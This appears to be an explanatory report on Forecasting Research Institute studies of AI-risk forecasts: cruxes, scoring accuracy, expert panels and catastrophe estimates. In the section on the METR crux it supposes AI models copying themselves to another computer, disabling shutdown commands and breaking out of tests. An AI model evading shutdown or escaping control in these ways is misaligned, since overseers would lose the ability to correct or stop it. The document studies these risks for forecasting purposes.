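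Each group's best crux was whether people who currently agreed with it would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants expect people they trust to change their minds only if important new evidence appears, though participants may instead be deferring to their peers. A question about peers therefore covers every kind of evidence that might appear by 2030, including kinds nobody has thought of, whereas a question about war covers only one. The question about peers is less useful for guiding research, because it does not identify the evidence that would change the peers' minds.

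The rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. FRI tested them by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 at random from the participants, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. The concerned group's top crux stayed near the top in nearly every draw. The skeptics' top crux ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but the order of most of their remaining questions was largely noise.

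### Why growth and capability milestones scored poorly

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median member of both groups. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half the participants in each group thought the answer had little to do with AI risk. Some remembered similar growth in the 1980s or late 1990s, so growth at that rate would not have shown that AI was transforming the economy. A question about much faster growth, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, had 8.93% of the maximum VOI for the median concerned participant, more than any crux with an answer by 2030.

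Another of the six was whether AI systems working alone would write five published academic reviews and five apps that reached Apple's top ten. Other capability milestones had some value for the concerned group but almost none for the skeptics. For example, the median skeptic gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of faultless code by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 65%, so neither would have been surprised if it did. Since both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100, they would mainly learn from a milestone how soon it was coming.

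Some questions scored badly because of how FRI had worded them. For example, both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the risk, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed either group's median forecast. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and a skeptic had already reviewed a paper presented as one.

Policy questions were also complicated because a law can both reduce a danger and be a sign that the danger has grown. If Congress required companies to test AI systems before releasing them, the tests might make AI safer, but Congress might have acted only because something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have considered both effects, so a VOI of zero does not show that they thought testing was useless.

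### The best shared crux

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people expect an answer to narrow their disagreement. For two forecasts a and b, FRI adds the divergence in each direction:

D = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

VOD is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement after the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no]

The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so FRI averages the logarithms of their odds and converts the result back into a probability. A positive VOD means they should end up closer together on average, and a negative VOD means they should end up further apart.

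The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Counting the ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

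The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (a concerned participant). The last row is calculated from the rounded forecasts.

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
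| D | | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds of a yes are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The average disagreement after the answer is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. That makes the VOD about 0.026, or 5.35% of the current disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report an expected reduction of about 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps in percentage points directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. Either way, the best shared crux should leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement, in expectation.

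Resolving the crux would bring Blake's and Yael's forecasts closer together only if METR did not find the dangerous capabilities, mostly because Yael would become less worried. If METR did find them, both would become more worried, but Yael's forecast would rise much more, widening the gap to about 30 points.

The concerned participants disagreed about how a yes would affect their forecasts. One would have added ten percentage points because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Another would have been slightly less worried, since evaluators good enough to find these capabilities by 2030 might catch the danger in time. A skeptic objected that the models might have the capabilities only in a weak form, and that a yes would prompt people to improve safeguards.

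The skeptics stood to learn far more from this question than they expected if the concerned group was right about its chance of resolving yes. The median skeptic put that chance at 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. When FRI recalculated the question's value of information (VOI) for the skeptics using the concerned group's probabilities, the median rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth place to second on the skeptics' list.

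### What would count as an answer

The answer is yes only if evaluators demonstrate all three capabilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. Each evaluating project applies its own standard of effectiveness, and if projects disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

A striking result in a controlled test might therefore not be nearly enough to resolve the question as yes. If testers gave a model access to a second computer and it copied itself there, that would be evidence that it can replicate, but the testers would have supplied the computer and nobody would have tried to stop the copy. A model that disables a shutdown command in a laboratory exercise might not survive a determined attempt to switch it off elsewhere. The wording also uses the plural "models", so it is unclear whether a single model must have all three capabilities.

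Even if an AI system broke out of a test and damaged other companies' computers, the answer would still depend on whether an evaluator concluded that leading models had all three capabilities.

The question could resolve yes at any time, but it cannot resolve no until its deadline of 31 December 2030, which is more than four years away as of October 2026. Even if no evaluator has reached the required conclusion so far, the concerned group would have only part of the reassurance it expected from a no.

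### Why one question cannot be expected to settle much

For a single question to settle a dispute, both sides must agree on what each answer would mean. Their present gap must then come entirely from disagreeing about which answer is likely:

gap = difference in P(C) × [P(U | C) − P(U | not C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would raise it to 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and lower it to less than 1% if it did not. Learning whether this happened would therefore remove nearly all of their disagreement. But to hold their present views, the first person must give such growth about a 1% chance and the second 44%.

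The real groups started 24.9 percentage points apart. Even if a yes made catastrophe certain and a no ruled it out, their estimates of the chance of a yes would have to differ by at least 24.9 points. If the risk were only 50 points higher after a yes than after a no, their estimates would have to differ by about 50 points. A decisive near-term test therefore requires both a large disagreement about the near term and agreement about what the result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who had such a question would probably disagree less already, because they could focus on it and compare their evidence long before the answer arrived.

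If two people give the crux the same probability, learning the answer cannot be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts. Each person's future forecast must average out to their present one, so the average gap cannot be smaller than the current one. The same is true of D, so VOD is zero or negative. Blake and Yael were expected to move closer only because FRI put the chance of a yes at 22.2%, while Yael had put it at 31.5%. Using Yael's own probability, Yael's forecast would stay at 22.9% on average. Using FRI's, it would fall to about 21.9%, which accounts for the one-point reduction.

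For the same reason, the concerned group's best crux was expected to push the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley saw a 20% chance that the safety researchers would halve their estimates, in which case Riley would fall to 15%, and would otherwise rise to 33.8%. Claire put that chance at 1% and would not have moved in either case. Averaging their odds makes the reassuring answer less likely than Riley thought, so the expected disagreement grows by about 10%. When only the concerned person moves much, a crux widens the gap if the skeptic thinks the reassuring answer is less likely than the concerned person does, and narrows it if the skeptic thinks that answer is more likely.

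Evidence can change people's minds even when its expected effect is small. The median skeptic would become ten times as worried if METR found the dangerous capabilities, but thought this very unlikely. Several such surprises together might move skeptics further. People who want to resolve the dispute would therefore do better to follow many kinds of evidence than to wait for one decisive test.

### Building chains of questions

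From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI tried another way of finding informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, each of whom built a chain of possible events leading towards human extinction from AI by 2100. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

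A typical interview lasted an hour and went through the following steps:

1. The interviewee estimated the probability of AI extinction by 2100.
2. They named an event that might happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would change their estimate substantially. It had to be at least 10% likely.
3. They gave a new estimate of extinction, assuming that the event had happened.
4. They repeated the process for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, each time assuming that the earlier events had happened.

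Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert starts with a forecast of 4%. She gives a 25% chance that AI will shut many people out of their bank accounts by 2030, which would raise her forecast to 8%. If that happens, she gives a 30% chance that developers will have to destroy a system that seeks power by 2050, which would raise her forecast to 20%. The consistency rule applies at each step, so her forecast must fall to 2.7% if the first event does not happen, and to 2.9% if the first happens but the second does not.

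The chains let people describe how several events together would affect their views, which they could not do in the 2023 collaboration. FRI staff then turned the events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction.

To see whether the interviews had been worth the effort, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions with later answers, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

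The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and people would fail to respond effectively. For the superforecasters, it averaged 6.34% of the maximum value of information (VOI), compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The second-highest, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Revenue from deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, came third at 1.68%. A measure of AI's commercial success may therefore be more useful than overall economic growth, which also depends on many other things.

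The platform questions were not an especially demanding baseline, because people on those sites usually choose questions that interest them, whereas FRI's interviewees were trying to find signs of extinction risk. The comparison shows that asking experts directly for such signs works better than choosing popular questions, but not that the interviews found the best signs available. The result also depends on the judgement of eight fairly skeptical superforecasters, who had to make some of their forecasts in a minute or less.

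As in the 2023 collaboration, the experts and superforecasters seemed to find different questions informative. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts gave more weight to questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned AI. This difference may reflect the experts' views on the risk more than their expertise, since 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%.

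The method was labor-intensive, requiring 24 interviews and a team of question writers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, with language models or paid members of the public doing some of the work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions opened on 12 August 2024, let a wider group of forecasters answer some of the project's questions.

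## How the forecasts have fared since 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published scores for the forecasts on them that September. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress.

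### Accuracy on the 38 questions

FRI compared scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary from person to person. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields scored almost identically, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

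The sample of college graduates did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Participants therefore knew much more than educated outsiders, but individually they failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the no-change rule did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On a question about a rare kind of attack, the rule gives a probability of zero and gets a perfect score if no attack occurs. A careful forecaster who gives a 2% chance scores slightly worse each time there is no attack, even if 2% is right. The rule's success does not show that the risk of extinction is low, because a rule that always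 predicts survival is right every year until extinction occurs.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and the median did not beat the trend. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but on AI most people erred in the same direction, which a median cannot correct.

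The near tie weakens the usual argument for preferring superforecasters, their record on short-run questions. But these questions did not separate skilled forecasters very well, because scoring rules like Brier's give nearly the same score to different low forecasts of an event that never happens.

### The AI forecasts

The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had given to what happened. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

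| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

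For the three test scores, the percentage is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, since any exact score would be very unlikely. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

The experts gave the four events an average probability of 24.6%, so they should have expected about one to happen. All four did, so the experts were wrong too, though less so than the superforecasters. The four ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' multiply to about 65, so if the outcomes had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. But the outcomes were far from independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results together. The evidence in the experts' favour is probably closer to a single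 ratio of between two and four, which is a modest reason to trust AI experts more than superforecasters about the pace of AI.

Forecasts of spending also look low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes a question about how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. During the persuasion phase, the superforecasters raised their median for 2030 slightly, while the AI experts cut theirs to $180 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The experts thus expected the decade's most expensive experiment to cost less than twice as much as a model that OpenAI released within five months of the tournament's end. Altman's figure may include more than computing power, but the difference is unlikely to be large enough to make the forecast accurate.

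### Climate technology

In green technology, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

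Specialists in both fields expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress, and the AI experts happened to work on one that progressed rapidly. If so, they deserve less credit for their smaller errors than the table suggests. But the two groups of specialists were different people, and FRI had only nine climate experts, so this explanation may read too much into a few answers.

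Another possible lesson is that software can improve much faster than industry can build. A test score can jump when a laboratory releases a new model, but carbon capture grows only as fast as companies finance and build plants. This difference fits the skeptics' view that AI systems could become very capable long before they controlled factories and mines. It is less reassuring about dangers that require little construction, such as an attack on computer networks.

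### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI had hoped that near-term results would help show whose forecasts for 2100 deserved more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared each group's median estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

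Neither superforecasters nor AI experts can therefore use these results to argue that more accurate forecasters share their view of AI risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that such estimates, unlike almost every other number given to policymakers, come from no validated model or method. One of the essay's two authors advises FRI's current expert panel and calls that work extremely valuable, so the objection is not to forecasting in general. FRI's result gives the essay some support, because checking forecasters' short-range accuracy was the most obvious way to validate their long-range forecasts, and it did not show whose estimates of AI risk to trust.

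The result does not prove that there is no link. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck hides correlations. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures (the share of the variation in each that is not noise), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

In a hypothetical case, if the true correlation between accuracy scores and risk forecasts were 0.3, and their reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, the observed correlation would be about 0.17. In a sample of 120 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.18 in either direction, so a study of that size could easily miss the link. A result near zero is therefore weaker evidence against a link than it sounds.

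The accuracy score also combines very different subjects. Someone who foresaw slow progress in hydrogen did not necessarily understand language models. On the AI questions alone, the AI experts, who had forecast higher risk, did better than the superforecasters. This is weak evidence that people who are more accurate about AI also worry more about it, because the two groups differ in many other ways. A fairer test would compare forecasters within each group, but four related AI outcomes are too few for that.

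### What forecasters expected in 2026

FRI's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked them about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

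*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065.

These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone whose beliefs matched the experts' medians would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between those points gives even odds by about 2057.

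In 2022 the AI experts expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did. By 2026 the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', but the panel and the definition had both changed. LEAP provides better evidence that superforecasters have changed their views, because it asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart. The question used the writer Nate Silver's scale of technologies' effects on society, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The superforecasters' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06.

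Even the revised forecasts may be too cautious. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was about four-fifths of what the superforecasters expected over eight months.

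*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts still fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The AGI question asks members to predict what most of them will agree on, so their answers are forecasts of opinion as well as technology. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its 2025 post presenting the first results, after readers of the post objected to how it described answers to another question about members' future judgements.

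### Newer forecasts of AI catastrophe

FRI does not appear to have repeated the 2022 questions with comparable groups. It has published no new forecast of AI extinction from the panel's experts or superforecasters. Although it has asked about AI catastrophe again, its write-up gives medians for experts but not for superforecasters.

That survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe on the scale used in 2022, with more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives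 the experts' overall forecasts alongside forecasts made by AI models.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The new panel's experts gave a forecast of 5% for 2100, between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% in 2022. The drop from 12% does not show that AI experts have become less worried, because the two expert groups differ. The new panel includes economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, whereas the 2022 sample was small and may have attracted people who were already concerned. The lower figure is consistent with such a bias in the 2022 sample, but news in the four years between the surveys could also have changed experts' views.

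In 2022 the AI experts put the risk by 2030 at 0.35%, or about 0.04 percentage points a year over a little more than eight years. The 2026 panel put it at 0.3% over only four and a half years, or about 0.07 points a year. On that measure, the new panel saw greater near-term risk than the old one, even though its forecast for the century was less than half as high.

The AI models' figures are medians from four systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI takes such forecasts seriously because one model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting test in July 2026. But the test can only use questions whose answers are known, so it has the same limitation as the human record. The models may also be repeating what people have written about AI risk. Their median for 2100, 12.3%, is very close to the AI experts'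 figure from 2022, which has been on the internet for years.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in also asking about smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn something about larger ones. The 2026 panel estimated the probability of one such event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both expert groups thought that, if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Superforecasters evidently do not think AI is harmless. Still, an incident with 50 deaths would have to be about 16 million times deadlier to reach the catastrophe threshold, so by itself it would be weak evidence about the larger risk.

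Other surveys report higher numbers, but for different events, so they do not update FRI's forecasts. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results on current trends. It counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. FRI's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers with a median of 10% for extinction and extreme disempowerment combined.

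### Whether the AI misses should raise the risk forecasts

Superforecasters gave low probabilities to AI results that then happened, and the 2026 experts' answers suggest that this matters for risk. The experts' forecast of an AI catastrophe was five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one for both 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. A superforecaster who accepts that link and learns that progress is faster than expected should raise their estimate of the risk.

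The misses also bear on how far to trust very small probabilities. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and it did. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, a sixth as high. Forecasters whom AI has surprised this often have some reason to doubt that they can tell a risk of one in 300 from one in 30.

Many low forecasts depended on doubts that an AI system would want to harm people, that it could defeat armies or that nobody would stop it. A high score in a mathematics contest shows that a system can solve problems, which does not resolve those doubts. Superforecasters also already thought AGI likely by 2100, so for them faster progress mainly means that the same events happen sooner.

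The 2022 median forecasts for extinction were 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. If the risk grows linearly between those dates and continues at the same rate afterwards, bringing the timetable forward by 20 years would raise the 2050 forecast to the figure originally implied for 2070, about 0.17%, which is nearly six times as high. The 2100 forecast would rise to the figure originally implied for 2120, about 0.52%, an increase of only about a third.

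The misses are therefore a strong reason to raise superforecasters' estimates for the next few decades, but a much weaker reason to raise their estimates for the whole century to the AI experts' level. This assumes that the speed of progress affects only when a catastrophe might happen. If rapid progress also makes mistakes harder to notice and correct, as the 2026 experts thought, the total risk rises too. Some of those experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but benchmarks cannot show whether there would be time for that.

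### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these among them:

- whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%;
- when the first advanced AI becomes publicly known;
- US spending on computer research and development, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in the labour force in OECD countries;
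- global surface temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power;
- the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two;
- whether anyone uses nuclear weapons and causes significant casualties.

The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. An affirmation would therefore favor the experts by a factor of nine, while the lack of one would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99% to 91%). It would take about 26 independent results of that smaller size to balance a single affirmation. The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would separate the groups even less, since both thought one very unlikely. The Bostrom question also depends on one man's opinion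 and his willingness to state it.

The economic questions may be more useful for understanding AI's effects outside tests. If AI systems keep passing difficult examinations while employment and the software industry follow their old trends, the people who doubted that more capable AI would quickly transform the world will look more accurate than they did on the benchmark questions. A sharp break in those trends would be evidence against their view. Nearly all the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration also resolve by the end of 2030.

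FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk from those who do not. Over this longer period, there should be fewer questions that forecasters can get right just by predicting no change. The last scored answer will still come seventy years before the target date of the extinction forecasts.
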